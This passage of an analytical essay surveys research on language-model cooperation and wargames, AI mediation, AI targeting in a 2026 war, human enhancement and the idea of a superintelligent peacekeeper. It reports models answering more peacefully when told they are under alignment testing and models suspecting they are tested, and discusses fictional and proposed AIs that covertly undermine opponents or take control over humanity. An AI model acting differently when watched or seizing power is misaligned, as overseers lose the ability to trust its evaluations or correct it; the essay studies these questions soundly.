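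When the researchers let another reasoning model, o3-mini, reason for longer, its average contribution to the common good rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. But its earnings fell from about 44 tokens a round to 37, less than the 40 that each player would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably explains much of the loss, because it costs the punisher one token and the victim three.

Studies from 2026 do not show steady improvement in cooperation. According to *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently defect in one-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models in groups of ten where they lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with success (0.16), but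 even a fairly strong link could go undetected in so small a sample. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations still differ in how they cooperate.

Small changes to a game can matter more than a model's ability. In one of the four games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when it had no memory of earlier rounds. It almost never cooperated with a memory of one or two rounds, nearly always did with three, and never did with five. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model almost always cooperated, regardless of memory length.

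Some results are more encouraging. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that emotion did not sway Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, and that they responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than simpler models did. This matters because reciprocity depends on noticing what a partner does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models cooperated more when they had signs that their partner was similar to them. This makes sense if similar players tend to reach the same decision, and it loosely resembles how Tennenholtz's programs cooperate with exact copies of themselves. For Gemini, extra reasoning hardly changed the pattern, except to make the switch from defecting to cooperating sharper.

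*CoopEval* also compared ways to restore cooperation. The most effective were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on the outcome, and mediators, to whom players can hand over their decisions. Repeating the game worked much less well when partners kept changing. These results fit Jackson and Morelli's view that peace depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce a deal. The capable models did use contracts and mediators once they had them, so greater ability might help keep the peace among parties that already have good institutions, even if it does not make parties generous without them.

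### What a test can show

Adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model look far more peaceful. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost and the numbers of civilian and military deaths. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness was 7.3 in those trials, compared with 20.7 in the others, and it was lower for every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 27 to almost zero.

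The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest influence on the models' answers, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths for 12 of them. This was mainly because success and public support came to matter less, since Chupilkin found no clear overall rise in the weight of civilian deaths. The experiment means that a reassuring score on a safety test may not predict how a model would behave when used for military decisions. It doesn't show that any model was lying, and people probably also answer differently in an ethics exam.

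Models can also suspect they are being tested, even when no one tells them. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that models in cooperation experiments mentioned this suspicion fairly often, especially GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning the researchers could read. The makers of closed models provide only summaries of the reasoning, so the suspicion may be just as common in those models but harder to see.

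Role-play experiments could also make models seem more violent than they are. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. This design ruled out refusal, which may be the most peaceful response. People also launch missiles in board games without wanting to kill anyone. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but the actions were still simulated.

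A further problem arises when a language model also acts as referee. In Rivera's games, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's actions, so its assumptions about war affected what happened next. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames can reveal how an AI adviser fails but cannot establish that it is safe. That seems right, but they also cannot establish that it is unsafe, since a model that destroys an imaginary country might refuse to recommend doing so in a real conflict.

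Most of these studies lack a human comparison. But Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

### Can AI help people agree?

A model that makes a bad president might still make a good mediator, the role Szilard gave his dolphins. The best-known experiment in AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, a language model that Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it on small groups in Britain who disagreed about subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and climate change.

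Each person first wrote down an opinion. The machine drafted a statement from these opinions that the whole group might endorse, the participants criticised it, and the machine revised it. The researchers had trained it on earlier rounds of human ratings to produce statements that groups would approve of. In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas reading one another's opinions alone did not have that effect.

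This is good evidence that AI can help people see what they have in common. That could be useful before a war if the two sides misunderstand each other, which is one of Blattman's five causes. However, the volunteers were not armed and nobody had to give anything up. Two governments could both endorse a statement that their border should be fair and peaceful, and still disagree about where it runs.

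Participants also had little reason to misrepresent their opinions, because the final statement did not affect anything they owned. Governments do have reason to bluff. The Habermas Machine can improve the wording of a statement and sometimes change people's minds, but it cannot check a government's claims about its army or enforce its promises.

Evidence beyond this experiment is limited. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that there has been much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models support public deliberation.

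In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A persuasive mediator might therefore lead enemies to agree on the basis of a false claim, and the agreement could collapse when one of them found out.

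In peace processes, mediators have so far used AI mainly to gather public opinion. In 2020 and 2021, United Nations envoys consulted more than 500 Yemenis and about 1,000 Libyans through an online platform whose software sorted the answers as they arrived. Such consultations can show an envoy what ordinary people would accept, and perhaps put some pressure on their leaders. But they are still far from a settlement between armed groups, because commanders can ignore the public and keep fighting.

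### AI in the war on Iran

Armed forces already use AI in war, chiefly to find targets. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues described Project Maven as the Pentagon's most prominent AI tool, built to analyse drone footage and identify possible targets. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a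 human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in June.

Whoever was to blame for Minab, Maven helped governments fight faster in a war they had already chosen. A more intelligent system might have recognised that the building was a school, which would have saved the children but not made the war less likely. Speed can also leave too little time for human judgement. A single officer checking a thousand targets one after another over 24 hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

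In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) see a similar danger in a nuclear crisis, where AI could overwhelm leaders with information, speed up escalation and amplify their existing blind spots. An officer in Petrov's position might then have far more data than Petrov had in 1983 but less time to question it.

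## Would enhancing people's minds make them less dangerous?

Unlike advice from a diplomat or a language model, enhancement would change the people who give the orders. Walker hoped to make them both more intelligent and more virtuous, but a technology might do one without the other. Since 2008, philosophers have debated whether greater intelligence alone would make a catastrophe more likely.

### Harming and helping

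Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu began the argument with a paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, which means improving people's ability to learn, remember or reason. They argued that doing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good, and that science keeps putting more destructive tools within reach of small groups and individuals. Among billions of people, a few will want to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so bring the danger sooner. They concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement, above all more altruism and a stronger sense of justice.

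In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu use examples to defend the premise that harming people is easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed ten years and a programme in every country to eradicate it. Someone who released a modified strain in the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster.

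The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the premise "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 and said that people can almost never save 32 lives in so short a time. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. Giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps is also quick.

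Persson and Savulescu reply that chances like Schuringa's are very rare, and they seem right. But the risk of catastrophe depends on more than how often individuals get a chance to kill or to rescue. It also depends on defences such as vaccines, and a good vaccine protects against everyone who might release that virus, however many there are. Persson and Savulescu also mention that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people at work, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Those safeguards work well with ordinary human motives, which weakens the case for changing those motives.

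Harris also thinks Persson and Savulescu worry too much about wickedness. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots, and that a merely incompetent person could cause a disaster. Moral enhancement would do little about incompetence, but cognitive enhancement might. The nuclear near misses of 1962 and 1983 support Harris, because both came from bad information, not malice. Persson and Savulescu accept that negligence is dangerous too, but they claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it would be enough.

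### Knowing what is right and doing it

Harris believes that education and better reasoning are the only forms of moral enhancement with a proven record. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs about other people, which argument can correct. A drug that weakened hostile feelings might also weaken good ones. Anyone who loves their family would feel a strong aversion to a person who tortured a family member, and Harris doubts that any treatment could remove only the aversions that people would be better without.

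Persson and Savulescu agree that argument helps against racism but doubt that it removes the underlying suspicion of outsiders, which they think broke out again in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. If the problem is weak will, teaching people more about right and wrong will not fix it. Since men commit most murders, one possibility Persson and Savulescu suggest is making men in general more like the men who are more empathetic and less aggressive.

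Harris's deeper objection concerns freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that nobody deserves credit for goodness they could not help. Persson and Savulescu reply that people would keep at least some freedom on either of two accounts of it. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that leads them to do what they already think right leaves them as free as a naturally good person is now. If freedom requires choices that nothing fully determines, no treatment could fully determine those choices either.

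This is a good reply for someone who chooses the treatment. But according to BioEdge's *Mandatory moral enhancement may be needed to avert Apocalypse*, Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement "would be compulsory", like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. A person who has to take a drug loses some freedom at that moment, whatever the drug does afterwards.

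In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu also defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block only the atrocious ones. They think people would keep extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom they lost. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris questions whether anything that removes the possibility of choosing to be good can count as moral enhancement. He has a point about the term, but preventing a massacre would still protect the intended victims, including their freedom.

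The two sides disagree less about research policy than their tone suggests. Harris accused Persson and Savulescu of wanting to hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, which would mean losing lives that faster science could have saved. They deny this and ask why society can't pursue both. They had said scientific progress was for the worse only "in one respect". But Harris's reading had some basis. The science journalist Ronald Bailey, in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, quotes the claim in their 2008 paper that the growth of knowledge "will be instrumentally bad for us on the whole".

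Elizabeth Fenton points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral enhancement would itself need major scientific advances, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow science down. Persson and Savulescu accept this and admit that finding a technique may take "quite possibly too much time".

Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that anyone can neatly separate cognitive enhancement from moral enhancement, because thinking well already requires some moral qualities. This is true of good judgement, which includes fairness to evidence and to other people, but a good memory or a talent for genetics depends less on moral qualities and is enough to make somebody dangerous.

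### Multiplying the people who could do it

In the example of Walker's malevolent amateur, better tools cancelled the benefit of enhancement by enabling more people to make a virus. Cognitive enhancement could cancel its own benefit in the same way. Suppose 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, which makes the yearly risk about 1 per cent. If enhancement gives ten times as many people that ability but halves each person's chance of using it, the yearly risk rises to about 5 per cent.

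| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance for each | Yearly risk | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 5% | 14 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 690 years |

If enhancement makes ten times as many people able to cause serious harm, the overall risk falls only if it also makes each of them more than 90 per cent less likely to do so.

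*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) calculates how long a civilisation is likely to survive if *E* people or groups can end it and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so. The probability of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*). To estimate *E*, Sotos searched a database of medical papers and found about 180,000 authors with at least five publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median survival time is 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). If the attack also took a lot of money, so that only 2,755 people or organisations could manage it, the median would be 251 years.

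Nobody knows *P*, and publishing five papers on genetics doesn't enable anyone to end civilisation, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the weapon never fails and that each person acts independently. But it does show that enhancement would have to lower *E* or *P* to reduce the danger. Sotos includes in *E* only people who can obtain a weapon, deliver it and overcome the defences against it, so better vaccines and detectors reduce *E*. Hatred, stupidity, folly and ineptitude all raise *P*, and greater intelligence should reduce at least some of these.

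Two populations with the same average risk can also differ in how that risk is distributed. Ten thousand people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe pose the same total risk as ten people with a one-in-a-thousand chance and 9,990 who are harmless. In the second population, a treatment that improved everyone except those ten would not reduce the risk. If the most dangerous people would refuse treatment, a voluntary programme could halve a country's average hostility without changing its risk of catastrophe.

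Enhancing many people's minds would add much less to the risk of nuclear war than to some other threats. Sotos estimates that about two people could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, and a more intelligent public would not increase that number. Improving those two leaders' judgement would have almost no downside, if it were possible and they agreed.

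### Torres's objection

Émile Torres has argued both for and against enhancement. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), written as Philippe Verdoux, Torres took Walker's view that enhancement was dangerous but less so than the alternatives. Torres argued that a ban on genetic engineering, for example, would drive the work underground, where amateurs would take fewer precautions, and that enhanced people might understand the new dangers better. Torres counted one or two kinds of threat to human survival before 1945 and 23 in a later list by Bostrom. This count is a weak measure of danger because four of the 23 entries are for "something unforeseen".

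A few months later, Torres (2010) was more doubtful in *If Only We Were Smarter!*. Larger brains appeared with the first stone tools, and as both improved, people drove more species to extinction. Average test scores rose during the twentieth century, while people acquired the means to destroy themselves. Torres suggested, not very seriously, that humans might copy the sea squirt, which digests its own brain.

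History supports the objection only weakly. Human brains have not grown noticeably in the last few thousand years, and nearly all of the increase in destructive power came in the last century. That increase came from accumulated knowledge and large organisations, both of which can keep growing even if nobody becomes more intelligent. Enhancement would speed up a process that will continue anyway, so the question is whether it would speed up the development of defences more than that of weapons.

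In *The case for radically enhancing humanity*, a 2018 essay for Slate, Torres distinguishes accidental disasters from deliberate ones. More intelligent people have fewer accidents and live longer, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes, so an enhanced population should be less likely to destroy itself by accident. Enhancement is less promising against people who want to cause a disaster. It might help a fanatic who hates outsiders to see the world as they do. But Ted Kaczynski, the Harvard-educated mathematician who killed three people with letter bombs, was already intelligent, and his worry about damage to nature had some basis in fact. Greater intelligence might only have helped him kill more people.

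Torres also cites Bostrom's calculation that improving the thinking of the world's ten million scientists by 1 per cent would speed up research about as much as adding 100,000 more scientists. The improvement would hardly be noticeable in any one person. Some of the extra research would go into developing vaccines, but some would go into developing dangerous pathogens.

### Changing minds or changing institutions

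Other critics think both kinds of enhancement aim at the wrong target. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martin and Arleen Salles, whose article Symons summarises in *Is moral bioenhancement even possible?*, object to explaining war, terrorism and poverty mainly by individuals' moral failings. They argue that social, political and economic forces make these evils possible and often encourage them. They also doubt that a disposition to be good is enough, since a kind person still has to work out what to do. And they see no assurance that enhanced people would support better institutions.

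Climate policy gives some support to this view. In a 2015 survey of forty countries, 78 per cent of people wanted their government to sign an agreement limiting emissions, but governments had repeatedly failed to agree on one. If most citizens already wanted the right thing, the fault lay somewhere in the process of turning their wishes into an international agreement. But people can want an agreement without being willing to make sacrifices for it, and the survey did not measure what they would give up.

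Persson and Savulescu reply that institutions consist of people, and that if most humans in history had shared the outlook of Diogenes, the Greek philosopher said to have lived in a barrel, the planet would not be running out of resources. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that changing minds is the easiest way to change how people behave. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma can want peace and still arm, and an inspection treaty could stop them from arming without altering anyone's brain.

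Glannon (2018), in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, argues that drugs would also need to have similar effects in a majority of people. The order in which states adopted them would matter too. In the oilfield dispute, war costs A 10 and B 15, and both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 75 to war. Suppose a drug makes A's people care more about the dead on both sides, so that war costs A 20. The range widens to between 40 and 75, which makes war less likely but lets B offer as little as 40. A's government would therefore want B to go first. A treaty could require both to act together, but then moral enhancement would depend on the kind of institution it was supposed to make unnecessary.

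It also matters whom people become kinder to. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that the human sense of justice evolved largely for members of the same group, and that hostility to outsiders may have helped to produce it. One substance they suggested was oxytocin, a hormone that some experiments have linked to trust. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that men who inhaled it were more generous to their own group and more willing to act against a competing group that threatened it. Other researchers have since failed to repeat several well-known findings about oxytocin, but if this one is right, the hormone would be a poor choice for preventing wars.

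### What has made people less violent

Nobody has tested moral enhancement on the scale that Persson and Savulescu want, but researchers have measured the effects of several smaller changes to people's brains and habits. Most of the successful ones seem to have worked by improving self-control or judgement, and few by raising intelligence.

Lead is the clearest case of a substance that both lowers intelligence and makes people more impulsive. It harms children's developing brains, and until the late twentieth century most cars burned petrol that contained it. Some researchers have attributed up to 90 per cent of the later fall in violent crime to reduced lead exposure. *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) combined 542 estimates from 24 studies and found a much smaller effect, partly because it corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. According to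 the final figures in Higney (2023), a 10 per cent reduction in lead goes with about 0.9 per cent less crime, and the removal of lead may explain 7 to 28 per cent of the fall in American homicide.

Even that may be too high, because poor districts tend to have both more lead and more crime, whether or not lead causes crime. When Higney and colleagues used only studies that dealt with this problem, for instance by comparing places before and after a change in the law, the average correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.01. A correlation that low can still matter in a large population, because so many other things influence whether any one person commits a crime.

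In *Childhood Lead Exposure and Criminal Behavior*, Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2014) followed Swedish children who had breathed different amounts of lead. They estimated that the fall in exposure after Sweden removed lead from petrol lowered the children's later crime by 7 to 14 per cent. The effect lasted into adulthood, although below a certain level further reductions made no difference. The published version, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (2020), covers 800,000 children and attributes a sizeable share of the effect on crime to traits other than cognitive ability. The 2017 working paper names these traits as aggression and rule-breaking, conscientiousness, and neuroticism.

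Therapy can change behaviour much faster. In 2017 Sara Heller and colleagues published two randomised trials of Becoming a Man, a programme for teenage boys in poor parts of Chicago. The trials included about 4,800 boys. The programme uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. In one exercise, a boy has thirty seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Nearly everyone fights for it. The leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball, and the partner often admits he would have handed it over.

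Taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 per cent while the programme lasted. In the first trial, which had a longer follow-up, the researchers could no longer detect a drop in arrests a year later, although more of the boys finished school. Questionnaires did not show that the boys had gained self-control or perseverance. Heller and colleagues suspect that the boys had learned to slow down and check whether their first reading of a situation was right, which is an improvement in judgement that has little to do with IQ.

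The economist Blattman ran a similar experiment in Liberia with Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan. They recruited 999 men in Monrovia who lived by theft, drug dealing and other crime, some of them former fighters in the civil wars. A lottery assigned the men eight weeks of therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy taught them to control their anger, plan ahead and think of themselves as ordinary members of society. Therapy or money alone reduced crime at first, but the benefits faded within a year. Ten years later, crime and violence were still down by about half among the men who had received both. The researchers think the money gave the men time to practise their new way of life before they had to earn a living from it.

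Drugs for attention disorders also seem to reduce crime, though the evidence is not from a randomised trial. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed 25,656 Swedes diagnosed with an attention disorder from 2006 to 2009 and compared each person's rate of criminal convictions on and off medication. The rate was 32 per cent lower on medication for men and 41 per cent lower for women. Comparing people with themselves rules out differences in genes and upbringing, but people may have taken their pills when their lives were already going well. The drugs improve attention and restrain impulses, and the benefit appears to last only as long as the treatment.

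Food supplements have had smaller effects. Bernard Gesch and colleagues gave 231 young British prisoners either a placebo or a supplement of vitamins, minerals and fatty acids. Those who took the supplement committed 26 per cent fewer disciplinary offences than the others over an average of about five months. They took all the ingredients together, so the trial cannot show which ones mattered. In 2024 Adrian Raine and Lia Brodrick combined 29 randomised trials of omega-3, a fatty acid found in fish, and found that it reduced aggression by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation or less. The trials lasted sixteen weeks on average, and almost none followed people after they stopped taking it. Nobody has shown that the supplements worked by making people more intelligent.

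An older American experiment separates intelligence from behaviour more clearly. In the 1960s, the Perry Preschool Project in Michigan offered two years of teaching to about half of 123 poor black children, whom the researchers had assigned largely at random. The IQs of those who attended rose at first, but the gain had mostly disappeared by the age of ten. The sample was small, but by forty, 36 per cent of those who attended had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not attend. The economist James Heckman and his colleagues later traced much of the benefit to better behaviour in childhood.

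These studies provide little evidence about war, because they measured robberies, fights and broken prison rules, many of them impulsive. Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression from planned aggression, and a treatment that reduces the first might not reduce the second. Patience and self-control would also help someone plan an attack over several years.

### Cleverer people to survive cleverer machines

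The strongest advocates of increasing human intelligence today are mostly people who fear AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend it as a way to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. They think the problem has a solution, but that people today are too easily convinced they have found it, just as medieval alchemists were convinced they could make gold. Experiments usually correct such mistakes eventually, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone before anyone could try again.

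They hope that people a step or two smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. This repeats the necessity claim, except that the weapon is now a machine. It also depends on better judgement, and nobody knows whether a higher IQ would bring that. Einstein spent decades on a unified theory of physics that did not work.

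Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would be much safer than AI because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. The comparison is fair, but the able men tried at Nuremberg also had ordinary human emotions and were still capable of a good deal of cruelty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of supergeniuses might try to seize power, so they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. Their plan therefore relies on good motives and good institutions as well as intelligence.

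Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which includes an argument called the reversal test. Few people think making everyone less intelligent would make human extinction less likely. If less intelligence would not help, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then more intelligence probably would.

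Benson-Tilsen starts from the same premise as Persson and Savulescu, that harming is easier than helping, but draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Good outcomes therefore need more ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should help people who want good outcomes more than people who want bad ones.

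Enhancing people's minds could make them more or less dangerous, depending on whether attackers already have the knowledge they need. If the instructions for a deadly virus are already public, extra intelligence will mainly help the people designing vaccines, which supports Benson-Tilsen's hope. If nobody has yet worked out how to make the virus, cleverer people might find out sooner, and many attackers could then use that one discovery, which strengthens Persson and Savulescu's worry.

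Benson-Tilsen has also collected reasons why amplification might backfire:

- Research that makes AI more powerful may use extra talent better than research that makes it safe, because many people can work on separate pieces of it and each advance leads quickly to another.
- Laws and treaties depend less on new ideas than on persuading people, which takes time however clever the negotiators are.
- Society has adapted its rules to the present range of ability, and people far outside that range might escape them.
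- The first people to use a risky new technology may be unusually willing to ignore other people's objections.

The point about adaptation answers the reversal test directly by giving a reason why the present level might be better than one slightly above it. Benson-Tilsen also considers a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control, in which case the child would do little damage. Despite these concerns, Benson-Tilsen still expects amplification to do more good than harm.

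Another reason for doubt is that greater intelligence would not by itself lead people to start working on preventing human extinction. If test scores followed the standard bell curve everywhere, about eleven million people would already have IQs above 145. The true number is probably lower but still in the millions, and very few of these people do such work. More intelligence would help those who do.

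### What parents can do in 2026

The main genetic method available now is embryo selection. A company reads the DNA of each embryo a couple has produced through in vitro fertilisation and calculates a score from thousands of small genetic differences associated with higher test results. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Selection doesn't change the embryo, so the child can only have gene variants that at least one parent carries, apart from new mutations.

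The gains from selecting embryos are modest. Suppose a genetic score accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in IQ across a population. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so the score can predict only about half as much variation among one couple's embryos. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. The expected gain is therefore 1.54 × √(0.10 ÷ 2) × 15, or about five IQ points. With five embryos it is about four. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising gains of more than six points. These averages assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which often doesn't happen.

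A much stronger method, iterated embryo selection, would breed several generations in the laboratory. Scientists would pick the best embryo, turn its stem cells into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from these and choose again. Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos for ten generations could add up to 130 IQ points. Biologists have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by that method. The estimate also extrapolates genetic scores far beyond the range of people in whom anyone has tested them.

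Enthusiasts have suggested that a few hundred million dollars and five to ten years might be enough to develop a method that adds 30 to 50 IQ points. The children would then have to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares say amplification is not a plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, when a child conceived today would be one or about five years old. They want governments to shut down the leading AI companies first.

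Even if AI posed no danger, the delay would be long. A child born in 2027 might begin serious research at 25, in 2052. If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent, the chance of one before then would be about 22 per cent. Heads of government tend to be in their fifties, so an enhanced president might take office around 2080, when the chance would have risen to about 41 per cent.

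## Should a superintelligence be given the power to keep the peace?

Enhancement would do nothing about the few dangerous people who refused it. A superintelligent enforcer would make large-scale violence impossible whatever people wanted. Yudkowsky (2001) gives the fullest early account of such an enforcer in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He called the arrangement the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He now considers his writing from that time obsolete, but few people have argued so directly that peace needs a single enforcer.

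### The Sysop Scenario

In the Sysop scenario, a superintelligence controls what people can do with all the matter in the solar system, much as an operating system controls what each program can do with a computer's memory. People can do what they like with the matter they own, but if someone tries to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt fails and they get the physical equivalent of an "illegal operation" message. Yudkowsky hoped that people would otherwise hardly notice the Sysop. Everyone alive would get an equal share of the solar system and could choose between living as software and staying on Earth. The Sysop would keep watch on Earth too, for example to stop people from creating a mind on a home computer to torment it.

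Yudkowsky was partly responding to *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as software in separate communities called polises. The polises are at peace, apparently because everyone is free, immortal and rich. Yudkowsky thought this too easy, and gave separate arguments for the cases where attack is stronger than defence and where defence is stronger.

If attack is stronger than defence, "it only takes one aggressor to make a war". Suppose many groups each build a superintelligence with their own idea of goodness. Most of these machines may be harmless, but Yudkowsky compares building them to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would pass 50 per cent with the sixty-ninth machine.

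If defence is stronger than offence, nobody can conquer anybody else. But then a ruler behind perfect defences could create trillions of minds and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it.

These arguments cover only the two extremes. In between, an attacker might be able to beat any single defender but not all of them together. An alliance could then stop the aggressor, or break into the torturer's polis, without giving anyone supreme power. Human alliances are unreliable because each member would rather let the others do the fighting, but superintelligences that could read one another's minds and hold one another to their promises might do better. The card argument also applies to the Sysop, which comes from the same pack. Drawing one card is much safer than drawing sixty-nine, but a wrong card could not be replaced.

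Yudkowsky did not want programmers to make this choice. He thought a well-designed AI would become a Sysop only if that would do the most good. He listed several objections, including that nobody can be trusted with so much power and that the suffering of people who hate the idea might outweigh its benefits. He called these factual claims, which the AI could presumably check. It could check how many people would hate the idea, but his list also includes the objection that imposing any single rule on everyone is morally wrong, and it is hard to see what observation would settle that.

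### Hobbes, Asimov, Bostrom and Goertzel

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for an enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a common power over them, people attack one another out of fear as well as greed, and cannot rely on one another's promises, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He concluded that they would do better to agree to obey a sovereign. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described more than three centuries later.

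Hobbes started from the fact that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of friends. Rulers are therefore never entirely safe from their subjects, and he thought subjects owed obedience only while the ruler could protect them. Neither limit would do much to constrain a superintelligence that nobody could harm. John Locke later mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by letting lions devour them, an objection that applies more strongly to a superintelligent ruler than to any king.

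Hobbes also saw that kings had no sovereign above them and faced one another like gladiators. He thought ordinary people suffered much less from this lack of a common ruler than from a lack of government at home, so he did not propose a world ruler. Nuclear weapons have made that judgement harder to defend.

In Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four Machines run the world economy and war has ended. Then small things go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule, and a few managers lose their jobs. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are deliberately causing these problems for people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without the Machines. They need no weapons to do this, and the story suggests that a machine could quietly undermine its political opponents precisely because it sincerely wants the best for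 people.

The case for a single enforcer is separate from the case for a machine. Bostrom calls a decision-maker that nobody can challenge a singleton, and in a 2006 essay he pointed out that a democratic world government or a dictatorship could also be one, as could a moral code that everyone shared, if it included effective means of enforcing itself. A singleton of any kind could end arms races, but if it went wrong, no rival would be left to correct it.

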